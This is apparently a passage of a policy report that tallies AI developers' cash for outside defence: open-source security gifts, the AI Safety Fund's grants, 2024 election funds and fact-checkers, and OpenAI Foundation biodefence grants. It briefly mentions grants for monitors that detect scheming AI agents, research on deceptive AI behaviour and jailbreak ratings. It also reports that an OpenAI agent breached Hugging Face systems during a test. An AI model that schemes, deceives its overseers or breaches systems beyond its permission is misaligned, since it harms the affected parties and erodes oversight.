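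But if Anthropic had given the same bodies a second $2.5 million within a month, both sides would have had good reason to say so, and neither did. AWS had called its own money additional, but Zemlin did not say the same of Anthropic's. It seems more likely than not that Glasswing's $2.5 million was Anthropic's share of the March pool, so the totals here count it once. That puts Anthropic's cash for open-source foundations in 2026 at $5.5 million, including a gift to the Python Software Foundation. If the March and Glasswing gifts were separate, the total is $8 million. A list of Alpha-Omega's donations by company would show which figure is correct.

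### Python and Apache

In January 2026, before both announcements, Anthropic promised the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years. The foundation looks after Python, one of the most popular programming languages, and runs its package registry, PyPI. *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal* (Willison, 2025) puts the foundation's annual budget at less than $6 million, so $750,000 a year adds more than an eighth to that budget.

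PyPI mostly deals with malicious packages after someone reports them, by which time people may have installed them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million* describes a plan to build tools that automatically review every package on upload. The foundation would first collect known malware so that it could design the tools around what malicious packages do. Some of the gift will also pay for the foundation's general work. *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation* (Willison, 2026) quotes the foundation's statement, which mentions community grants, the running of PyPI and a programme that employs developers to work on Python.

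In October 2025 the foundation withdrew from a $1.5 million grant for Python security that the US National Science Foundation had been ready to make. The agreement would have required it to affirm that it ran no programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion. Anthropic's gift came 11 weeks later and was the same size. Part of the gift is for general work, whereas the grant was for security alone, so the gift may not fully replace the lost security money.

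Anthropic's $1.5 million donation to Apache has fewer conditions. The Apache Software Foundation (2026) said the money would help fund build systems, security processes, project services and community support across hundreds of projects. It did not say how long it would take to spend the money. If it spends it all in one year, it may struggle to keep up the extra spending the year after.

### GitHub's fund for individual projects

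Foundations tend to help large projects and whole ecosystems. GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, also runs a Secure Open Source Fund that pays individual projects directly. By March 2026 the fund had supported 138 projects with more than 200 maintainers in 38 countries. GitHub announced another $5.5 million for it in *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, on the same day the $12.5 million pool was announced.

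This $5.5 million is a mix of cash and credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. GitHub did not publish the split, but its terms for the spring 2026 session give a rough idea. Each project was to receive $10,000, $100,000 in Azure credits, a subscription to GitHub's coding assistant, and three weeks of security training. If the whole $5.5 million went to cash and credits in those proportions, it could support 50 projects, and only $500,000 would be cash. The $10,000 might let a volunteer take a few weeks off paid work, but many small projects would have trouble using $100,000 of cloud computing.

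Cloud credits do have uses in security. AWS runs a separate credit programme for open-source projects, and OpenSSF's *Empowering Open Source Security with Scalable Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of Gradle, a software build tool. Every change to Gradle triggers tens of thousands of tests, and the credits pay for enough machines to run these tests and vulnerability scans without a long wait. Gradle would otherwise need cash for those machines. However, the programme also covers ordinary hosting costs, so only part of it would pass the purpose test. The $15.5 million total excludes both AWS's credits and GitHub's $5.5 million.

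### Restrictions, duration and scale

A gift with few restrictions lets a foundation spend money wherever it is short, including on routine needs such as servers and accounts. An earmarked gift gives the donor and the public more assurance that the money will go to defence. GitHub favours earmarking, and reports that its fund gets the best results when it ties money to specific security improvements. Ruth Suehle, Apache's president, instead stressed sustained investment in neutral infrastructure that the community governs. The choice affects how much of a gift counts as defence funding. All of the March pool is for security, whereas an unknown part of the Python and Apache gifts will pay for work that has little to do with defence.

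| Date | Donor and recipient | Sum | Permitted uses | Stated duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Microsoft and Google to Alpha-Omega | $5M | Security of open-source projects | None; renewed in 2023 |
| May 2023 | Microsoft and Google to Alpha-Omega | $5M | Security of open-source projects | None |
| January 2026 | Anthropic to the Python Software Foundation | $1.5M | Mainly security, plus the foundation's core work | Two years |
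| March 2026 | Five corporate groups to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $12.5M | Helping maintainers check and fix vulnerabilities | None |
| March 2026 | GitHub to its Secure Open Source Fund | $5.5M in cash and Azure credits | Security training and support for individual projects | None |
| April 2026 | Anthropic to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $2.5M, probably part of the March pool | Helping maintainers respond to AI-found flaws | None |
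| April 2026 | Anthropic to the Apache Software Foundation | $1.5M | Infrastructure, security and community | None |

If the March donors paid equal shares, OpenAI and Anthropic together promised about $8 million in cash to foundations in 2026. That is less than 1% of the credits and subsidised access the two companies have announced for cyber defence. Sentry, a much smaller company that sells error-tracking software, raised its yearly open-source budget from $750,000 to $1 million in 2026, according to Miricioiu (2026), in *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*. At $1 million a year, Sentry would give more in three years than OpenAI's probable share of the March pool, though it splits the money between maintainers and foundations, and not all of it is for security.

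Sentry's budget also recurs, whereas only one 2026 gift from an AI developer, the one to Python, has a stated term of more than a year. Short or unstated terms make it hard for a foundation to offer permanent jobs. Alpha-Omega's resident engineers started on six-month contracts, which it has since renewed for another six. If each engineer costs $200,000 a year, a plausible figure for skilled security work, all 26 cost $5.2 million a year. The March pool could pay them for about two years and five months if Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF spent none of it on audits, registries or anything else.

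## What has the AI Safety Fund paid for?

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund, which makes grants to outside researchers who study the risks of the most capable AI models. It raised between $10 million and $12 million, about as much as the open-source gift those companies helped fund in March 2026. It has awarded about $9.2 million in two rounds. Most of the projects known by name measure what AI models can do, which helps outside defenders only indirectly.

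### Two rounds and a change of manager

The four companies set up the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded earlier that year. Four philanthropic donors joined them: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype. The Forum's launch announcement, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, gave priority to new evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, and to red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully.

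The Meridian Institute, a US nonprofit consultancy, ran the fund at first. A committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers advised it. For the first round, which began in April 2024, the fund approached researchers itself instead of holding an open call, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000 each.

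The second round was an open competition. In November and December 2024, the fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and synthetic content, such as faked images. The calls closed in January 2025. On May 12, before the fund had announced any winners, its manager, the Meridian Institute (2025), said it would wind down by the end of September. It blamed a shrinking supply of work and the funding climate for US nonprofits. The Forum, which dates Meridian's announcement to June, took over the fund. It awarded 11 grants worth more than $5.2 million in November 2025 and published the recipients' names in December.

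Applicants had therefore waited about ten months. The cybersecurity call asked for tests of whether models could find and exploit new vulnerabilities. Five months after the awards, Anthropic's researchers reported that Mythos Preview was finding and exploiting them in some of the world's most carefully checked software. The fund limited projects to a year, so grantees who started on time would have been less than halfway through by then.

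Meridian's closure also brought the fund closer to its corporate donors. Meridian had described the fund as independent of them, and the calls for proposals included a promise that critical views of a donor would not rule out a proposal. The Forum now chooses the grantees, and its six board members work for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models the grantees are paid to examine for dangers. There is no evidence that any company has influenced a grant, and company experts sat on the advisory committee from the start. But a researcher who hopes for a second grant now has more reason to avoid embarrassing a donor.

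### Whose money, and how much is left

The companies have never published how much of the fund they contributed. The launch announcement gave one combined figure for all eight donors, "over $10 million in initial funding". If the companies together gave as much as the philanthropists, they contributed $5 million to $6 million, but the real split could be very different.

Other joint funds have been more open. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. AISI has reported that the fund totals £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That contribution, roughly $7 million, is equivalent to more than half of everything the AI Safety Fund has raised.

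The size of the fund is also uncertain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) calls it a $12 million initiative, while the Forum's website still gives "$10 million+". The report also puts the total allocated at more than $10 million, but the two rounds add up to about $9.2 million. Management costs or smaller grants outside the two rounds could explain the difference, but the Forum has not published a breakdown. The fund could have between almost nothing and $2.8 million left, depending on which figures are right. At the second round's average of about $473,000 a grant, $2.8 million would pay for five more projects.

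These figures are all awards, and the amount that grantees have received is not public. The Forum's tax return for the year to June 2024, reproduced on the website Siviq, shows $2 million in membership dues, no donations received and no grants paid, so any first-round payments in those months must have come from elsewhere, presumably Meridian. The return for the year to June 2026 should show what the Forum has paid since it took over, but it may not appear until early 2027, because the Forum signed its first return more than seven months after the year ended.

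The awards average about $3 million a year over the 37 months from the launch to early December 2026. Even if the four companies supplied all of that money, they would have averaged about $740,000 each a year, less than Sentry's open-source budget for 2026.

The fund probably turned away some good work for lack of money. It received over 100 proposals for the 11 grants in its second round. If each applicant had asked for the average sum awarded, the requests would have come to at least $47 million, about four times the whole fund. Some of those proposals were surely weak, and researchers apply for many grants they don't expect to win. AISI had even more competition, with over 800 applications for its first 60 grants.

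There is no sign that the donors have added money since. The launch announcement's phrase "initial funding" suggested that more might follow, and an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page invited researchers to register their interest in future rounds. By August 2026 the invitation was gone, and the page listed two rounds and reserved the remaining money for "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent problems. The Forum is still active. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, published in November 2026, presents a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, but does not mention new grants. The companies greatly increased their cyber programmes in 2026, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the lack of news about the fund.

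### What the grants paid for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the second-round recipients and their project titles, but gives no project descriptions or grant amounts. The table sorts the projects by what they seem likely to produce.

| Likely product | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for outside defenders | California Institute of Technology (Caltech) | Detecting biological threats that mimic proteins |
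| Measurement of models | Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biological risks |
| Measurement of models | FAR.AI | The gap between language models' safety and their adversaries |
| Measurement of models | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments |
| Measurement of models | Morgan State University | How people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI |
| Measurement of models | Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and a study of human performance, probably for industrial control systems |
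| Measurement of models | SecureBio | Whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could lead to large-scale harm |
| Measurement of models | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cyber risks from agents that can operate a computer |
| Oversight of agents | Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by agents |
| Oversight of agents | Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of many agents |
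| Oversight of agents | University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of agents |

Only Caltech's BioSentinel looks like a tool someone could use to stop an attack. Companies that make DNA to order often check requests against lists of known dangerous sequences. A protein designed to imitate a toxin might work the same way but have a different sequence, so these checks could miss it. If BioSentinel can recognise such imitations, DNA suppliers and public health laboratories could use it directly.

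Seven of the 11 projects measure models. Many use benchmarks, which score models on a fixed set of tasks, or uplift studies, which test how much AI improves people's performance. In addition to the AI Safety Fund's two rounds, the Frontier Model Forum is funding an uplift study with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, one group of novices attempts a laboratory procedure with a leading AI model, and another attempts it with only the internet. A difference in their success rates would show how much the model helps.

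Some of these measurements could help defenders make decisions, though they wouldn't repair any equipment. If Morgan State finds that analysts catch more intrusions with AI, a water utility would have a better reason to apply for Daybreak credits. Operators could use a benchmark for industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps and turbines, to see which attacks are becoming easier.

The other three projects concern the oversight of AI agents. Apollo's project, on "black box" monitors for scheming, is the closest to a defensive product. These monitors look for signs that a model is secretly pursuing aims its operators would reject, without access to the model's inner workings. A hospital or bank that runs agents could in principle use such a monitor without the developer's help. The Toronto and Decentralized AI projects look more like basic research.

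None of the 11 listed project titles mentions synthetic content, although it was one of the second round's four topics and the annual report includes it among the risks that the grants address. One of the projects may cover it under a broader title. The AI Safety Fund's request for proposals on AI agents (*RFP*, 2024) had asked for ways to test whether watermarks and other marks of origin survive tampering. Such tests could have helped newsrooms and election officials.

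The first-round grants are harder to classify. The Forum reports that the 12 grants went to biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour by AI. It has described two finished benchmarks in more detail, and both test AI models.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can give troubleshooting advice that normally comes from an experienced virologist. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virus research, and many include original photographs or microscope images. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it. Nemesys built the other benchmark, which has about 1,000 prompts covering the steps towards a bacterial weapon. The Forum said in June 2025 that Nemesys had finished the work, but the dataset was still being withheld in December while reviewers checked whether publishing it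 would itself be dangerous.

### Does the fund count as outside defence?

The grants pass two of the three tests for voluntary giving, because their recipients are outside the companies and no law required the companies to contribute. It is less clear whether they pass the third, the purpose test.

A good evaluation can protect many people. If SecureBio's test shows that a model gives expert advice on growing viruses, the developer can add safeguards before releasing it, and a regulator can check whether the developer has done so. Independent testers are valuable because developers might ignore or play down such results if they came only from their own staff. Few buyers other than developers and governments would pay these testers.

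The Forum described the fund as an important part of fulfilling its members' 2023 White House pledge to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their AI systems. As with the two cyber benchmarks that Anthropic supported, an evaluation result protects nobody until a developer or government acts on it. Funding model evaluations is useful, but it gives hospitals, utilities and maintainers no additional resources.

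The fund's calls for proposals support this reading. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity listed tests of models' offensive skills, uplift studies, tests of deception such as phishing, and forecasts of AI's effects, but no tools for finding or fixing flaws in other people's software. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity was similar, but also listed research on removing dangerous knowledge from models and making their safeguards harder to strip out. Both calls accepted other relevant ideas, which may be how Caltech's project qualified.

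The defence total therefore excludes the fund, along with Anthropic's benchmark grants and the OpenAI Foundation's grants for model safety. Caltech's grant is the exception because it supports direct outside defence. The biosecurity call capped budgets at $600,000, so the second round probably gave no more than that to such work. A broader count would add Apollo's grant for a monitor, which the agents call capped at $500,000. Together, the two grants would total at most $1.1 million, or about 12% of everything the fund has awarded, and philanthropic donors paid an unknown share of that. Some of the ten first-round grants that the Forum has described only by theme could raise the figure, but none of the three themes suggests a tool for outside defenders.

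## What did the 2024 election funds pay for?

The clearest case of AI developers paying outsiders to protect elections is the Societal Resilience Fund, which OpenAI and Microsoft launched with $2 million in May 2024. It paid mainly for teaching people about AI, and its training for election officials began only in November, after most of that year's elections. Google and Meta spent more on fact-checkers but have since withdrawn part of that support.

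### The threat and the Munich accord

More than 40 countries were due to vote in 2024, and OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) describes two recent incidents that had alarmed election officials. In January, an apparently AI-made imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's primary. In Slovakia, similar audio seemed to capture a leading candidate claiming to rig the September 2023 election. Many analysts also worried about the volume of false content, because AI had cut the cost of producing it to almost nothing.

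On February 16, 2024, 20 technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the Munich Security Conference, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, and the list later grew to 27. The accord, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that imitate candidates or officials, or that mislead people about how to vote. Its definition excludes written messages, so it largely left out cheap mass persuasion by text.

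The companies made eight commitments, to last through 2024:

1. develop ways to identify AI-made content or certify where content came from
2. assess their models for election risks
3. try to detect deceptive election content on their platforms
4. respond appropriately to what they find
5. share good practice, and possibly tools, across the industry
6. tell the public how they are handling the problem
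7. keep consulting civil society groups and academics
8. support public awareness and resilience

Only the eighth commitment refers to supporting outside organisations, and a company could meet it in other ways, such as running its own education campaign or releasing an open-source tool. The accord sets no minimum sum. Most of the other commitments concern the companies' own models and platforms, so money spent on them would fail the recipient test.

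### How well the companies kept their promises

A year later the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, reviewed the companies' reports in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It used three sets of reports: replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, updates for the accord's website in September, and replies to the Center's own request in December. The Center rated each commitment as met, partly met or not reported, and left out any that did not fit a company's products. Each company kept its best rating from the three rounds.

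The reviewers also accepted the companies' claims without checking them against outside evidence, according to the Center's appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The ratings are therefore about as favourable as the companies' own reports could support.

The companies' reporting was patchy. About 85% of them answered Warner, but only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. On average, companies addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok replied all three times and reported progress on several commitments. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, but didn't explain what they did about it.

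The ratings do not measure whether voters were safer. The Center wanted future signatories to pay into a common pool for independent audits, which would at least let outsiders check what companies had done.

### Where the $2 million went

Microsoft (2024) presented the Societal Resilience Fund as a way to follow through on the accord and on the companies' earlier promises to the White House. It named four recipients but not each one's share. The fund came to a tenth of a cent for each of the two billion people Microsoft expected to vote that year.

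Older Adults Technology Services (OATS), part of the US membership organisation AARP, is the only recipient whose share is known. It received $450,000 to teach Americans over 50 the basics of AI through classes, online sessions and printed or digital guides. The training was meant to help people protect themselves against misuse of AI and benefit from the technology. The published plans do not separate lessons that would clearly pass the purpose test, such as one on recognising a cloned voice, from lessons closer to customer education, such as one on getting more out of a chatbot.

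The other three named recipients would have received about $517,000 each if they split the remaining $1.55 million equally. One of them, International IDEA, is an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. It used its grant to train election officials and civil society groups at workshops in Malaysia, Albania, South Africa, Panama and Senegal. The work reached electoral authorities from more than 70 countries, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Electoral Authorities Need an AI Framework*. An equal share would come to about $7,400 per country, which seems cheap for training the people who run elections.

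The training came too late to protect most voters in 2024. International IDEA's *AI Literacy for Electoral Actors* dates the first workshop, in Kuala Lumpur, to November 2024. One participant was the chief electoral officer of the Indian state of Goa, and India had finished its general election in June. In December, officials from nine countries, including Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia, joined a three-day course in Tirana, according to the Central Election Commission of Albania's *Microsoft and OpenAI, Training in Tirana on Artificial Intelligence application in elections* (2024). The series ended in Dakar in autumn 2025. The training could still help with later votes, and Stockwell's *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (2025) counted more than 100 national elections due in 2025.

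The last two recipients work on how companies label AI-made media. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops a standard for attaching a record of origin to a file. It planned a campaign to explain these records and watermarks, which are hidden marks, to the public. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, planned to update its guidelines for synthetic media and collect examples of their use. It published new case studies in November 2024 (Partnership on AI, 2024). It had already released ten in March, before the fund existed, so the grant may have extended this work but did not start it.

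Both organisations are outside OpenAI and Microsoft, so the grants pass the recipient test. But Microsoft helped found C2PA, and AI companies need common labelling standards for their own products. So these grants are less clearly gifts to outside defenders than the money for election officials is.

### Google's and Meta's money for fact-checkers

Google and Meta mostly supported information defence through fact-checking organisations, which investigate public claims and publish what they find. These arrangements began well before the 2024 elections and covered much more than AI.

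In 2022, Google granted $13.2 million for the Global Fact Check Fund, which makes grants to fact-checkers around the world. The Brennan Center gives the figure as €25 million, but it appears to have confused this grant with Google's 2021 pledge of that amount to the European Media and Information Fund. The British charity Full Fact also received more than £1 million from Google in 2024, directly or through funds that Google supports, and used Google's help to build AI tools for fact-checkers (Full Fact, 2025).

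Meta's contribution is harder to classify. The company pays independent fact-checkers to assess posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. This protects users but also improves Meta's own platforms, so the payments are at least partly a purchase. In 2024, Meta's payments supplied an average of 45.5% of fact-checking organisations' revenue, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026).

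In the network's survey, 5% of fact-checking organisations reported a formal agreement with an AI company in 2024, and 2.9% (about four organisations) did in 2025.

### How much deceptive AI content appeared

By May 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, had found AI interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections since January 2023, TechInformed reported. They then confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the UK general election and 11 during the European elections, according to Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. The US presidential campaign had far more, though the Institute called the volume "still relatively moderate", according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

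The Alan Turing Institute found no conclusive evidence that AI had meaningfully affected the result of a 2024 election. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, gave two main reasons. AI produced little misleading material compared with other sources, such as false statements by politicians, and the people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with them. Stockwell also found other harms, including that some voters could no longer tell whether real material was authentic and that fake pornography distressed female politicians. Online rumours that a real UK candidate was an AI invention also led to abuse.

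The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar view by a different method. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the year's elections. Half of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used an AI copy of his own voice to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that hiring a voice actor or video editor to make something similar without AI would cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

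They also cite a collection of misinformation about the US election in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or selectively cut video, were seven times as common as AI-made content. In their view, a propagandist's main difficulties are reaching people and finding an audience that wants to believe the message, and AI helps little with either.

A public database will miss fakes that people share only in private messages, and another tracker, which started a few months earlier, listed 133 cases. Kapoor and Narayanan also priced each item separately. A few hundred dollars per item is cheap for one fake video but expensive for thousands of messages written for different voters, where AI would save a propagandist the most money. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the low counts are weak evidence about later elections.

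### Why low harm is not evidence that the money worked

Little of this can be due to the fund. The UK and European elections took place within about two months of its launch, before International IDEA had trained any officials under it. Some older Americans may have taken an OATS class before voting in November, but $450,000 could reach only a small part of the US electorate.

There are also several explanations that don't involve the fund. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a flood of effective misinformation. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) points to incentives rather than the quality, cost or distribution of fakes. Influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because deception could bring legal trouble or damage their reputations. The US communications regulator fined the person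 behind the fake Biden calls $6 million, three times the size of the fund. Google and OpenAI also stopped their chatbots from answering some election questions late in the US campaign.

To get better evidence, OATS could have randomly chosen which applicants took its classes at once and which waited a few months, then tested both groups on real and faked recordings before the second group started. If the first group did no better, the training had not worked, even if the election was calm. The low counts are not evidence that the training was useless either, because it may help people when fakes become more common.

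### What happened after 2024

The accord's commitments expired at the end of 2024. In September 2025 OpenAI continued its partnership with OATS through a new multi-year programme, announced in *Partnering with AARP to help keep older adults safe online* (2025). The programme includes training, grants to local groups and an annual survey, but OpenAI did not publish its value. The announcement covered scams, privacy and everyday use of AI but not elections, although the US midterms were about 13 months away. One video teaches people to ask ChatGPT whether a message looks fraudulent, which could protect their savings and also teaches them to use OpenAI's product.

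Support for fact-checkers fell more sharply. In January 2025 Meta announced that it was ending its US fact-checking programme, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accused fact-checkers of political bias. Nearly 160 fact-checking projects, about a third of those active worldwide, then took part in Meta's programmes, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). Most programmes abroad continued, but Meta's average share of fact-checkers' revenue still fell to 34.3% in 2025, and TikTok's fell from 11.9% to 5.1%.

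Google also cut its support for fact-checking. It ended its funding of Australia's AAP FactCheck, as UTS (2025) reported, and retired ClaimReview, a tagging system that had helped search engines display fact-checks. In October it stopped supporting Full Fact, which attributed the decision to a perceived need to please the US administration. Full Fact has an interest in the matter, but political pressure is at least as plausible an explanation as fading public attention. Full Fact still lists £205,978 from a Google charitable fund and £342,712 from Meta in 2025, which together made up 18% of its income. Technology companies had previously supplied more than a third.

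By early 2026, 76% of the organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis. The technology companies contributed to this, as did the US government when it closed its foreign aid agency, which had funded media work in many countries. In 2025, 30 fact-checking outlets closed and 10 opened (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). In mid-2026, 437 were still active, only 27 fewer than at the 2024 peak.

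Other funding has replaced only some of what fact-checkers lost. One round of the Global Fact Check Fund gave $30,000 each to 25 of 51 eligible applicants, according to Poynter's *IFCN awards $750,000 to 25 fact-checkers navigating a funding crisis*. The $750,000 total was less than Google's support for Full Fact alone in 2024. At the 2026 conference that Jacobson covered, the media executive Peter Erdelyi urged fact-checkers to seek paying customers, such as insurers that want to track false claims. That could keep skilled staff employed, but private work for insurers does little for voters.

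Meta may soon end more of its payments to fact-checkers. In September 2026 it began testing Community Notes, in which users write corrections to misleading posts, in 16 Latin American countries. It intends the notes to replace professional fact-checking there but has set no date, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, objected to the plan, partly because the people who write notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. The notes may therefore get worse if those fact-checkers close.

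## What has been given for biological defence and wider resilience?

AI developers and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, have promised much more for biological defence than for elections. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered a new British laboratory up to £200 million in non-cash help. The Foundation gave $17.2 million in cash to a project that looks for new viruses in sewage. It has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and preparing society for AI, but little of what it has announced so far is clearly for defence.

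### What biological defence involves

A model that helps a scientist design a drug might also help someone make a dangerous virus. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that in August 2026 RAND, a US research organisation, proposed nine measures against this risk. They include restricting access to dangerous data and materials, detecting misuse early, and preparing health services well enough to deter an attack. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

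Much biological defence work is physical. Software can compare genetic sequences, but people still have to collect samples, run laboratory machines, test vaccines and store masks. Model credits cannot pay for these tasks, so biological defenders need cash at least as much as software maintainers do.

### The OpenAI Foundation's billions

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a business in 2019. In October 2025 it reached an agreement with regulators that left the board of the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in charge of the business and settled how much of the business the nonprofit owned. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued that stake at $130 billion. The Foundation made its $25 billion commitment the same month, without a time frame. In 2024 it had granted only $7.6 million.

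In March 2026, the board's chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. One billion dollars is less than 1% of the 2025 value of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI.

This $1 billion is separate from the $1 billion that OpenAI, the company, pledged for cyber defence in September. The company made that pledge under increased scrutiny over a July test in which one of its AI agents breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

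Most of the OpenAI Foundation's announced grants are for medicine and communities. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) set out more than $125 million for scientific datasets. On the same day, a North Carolina cancer centre announced $40 million from the Foundation, probably part of that sum, for data that could improve personalised cancer vaccines (ABC7 San Francisco, *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research*, 2026). The Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 US nonprofits that share $50 million for community services, arts and journalism. In October, the Rockefeller Foundation announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to improve city services.

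| Announced | OpenAI Foundation programme | Sum | Outside defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | First life-science grants, including Alzheimer's research | $100M | No |
| By June 2026 | AI resilience | More than $130M, not yet final | Partly |
| September 2026 | Public Data for Health | More than $125M | Mostly not |
| October 2026 | People-First AI Fund, second round | $50M | No |
| October 2026 | City services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50M between the partners | Mostly not |

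The OpenAI Foundation funds defence through its AI resilience programme, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. By early June, the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biological threats, cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. In biology, the Foundation wants defences that work against any pathogen, such as early detection, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. In cyber defence, it plans to concentrate on organisations that cannot afford their own.

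These are sensible priorities, and cash could pay for all of them, but only the first two areas are clearly outside defence. This report excludes model safety grants from the defence total for the same reason it excludes most of the AI Safety Fund's grants. Research on young people may help schools and parents make better decisions, but it also does not directly protect anyone. If the four areas received equal shares, biological and cyber defence would together get about $65 million.

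The actual split is unknown. Zaremba promised to publish the grants soon, but on October 1 the OpenAI Foundation's home page still listed that essay as its latest news on AI resilience. The only recipient known by name is SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the virology test described earlier. If its $17.2 million came from the $130 million, it received about 13% of the total.

Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity, which became safer as societies added fire departments, building codes and electrical standards. The comparison is a good one, but it gives little support to the case for philanthropy, because cities mostly pay for fire departments through taxes and builders have to follow the codes.

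### Finding an outbreak in three days

SecureBio uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads all kinds of genetic material in a sample without anyone choosing in advance what to look for. Ordinary disease surveillance tests for known threats, so it could miss a pathogen engineered to be unlike them. Staff collect wastewater and nasal swabs, and a laboratory prepares and sequences the genetic material. Software then searches the results for signs of engineering, and an AI system helps analyse anything suspicious.

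The whole process takes 14 days, and SecureBio plans to use the grant to cut this to three within a year. An outbreak that doubles every three days would grow almost thirteenfold in the 11 days saved. SecureBio expects most of the improvement to come from faster transport, automated sample preparation and better data processing, with little need for new research.

The grant will also let SecureBio make fuller use of equipment it already has. Its laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because the disposable parts for the sequencing machines are expensive. SecureBio will take nasal swabs in three more cities and pay outside consultants to look for ways an attacker could evade the system. It describes the project as a demonstration and says protecting a whole country would take much more money.

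SecureBio also tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks, so the grant creates a possible conflict of interest. The terms limit the money to detection work, which has its own leadership and budget, and leave SecureBio free to publish what it likes. In April, while the Foundation was still considering the grant, SecureBio's AI team published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that found serious weaknesses in its safeguards. The team evidently felt able to criticise OpenAI with millions of dollars at stake, though a gradual softening of tone would be harder for outsiders to notice. OpenAI also pays SecureBio directly for evaluations, including the GPT-5.5 assessment, and those payments are probably a bigger risk to its independence than the grant.

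### Is the Foundation's money a developer's gift?

There is a reasonable case for treating the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants as funding from an AI developer. The Foundation controls OpenAI, shares its name, and has put one of OpenAI's co-founders in charge of the grants. OpenAI will probably get some of the credit for what they achieve, and could point to them when critics ask what it is doing about the dangers of its models.

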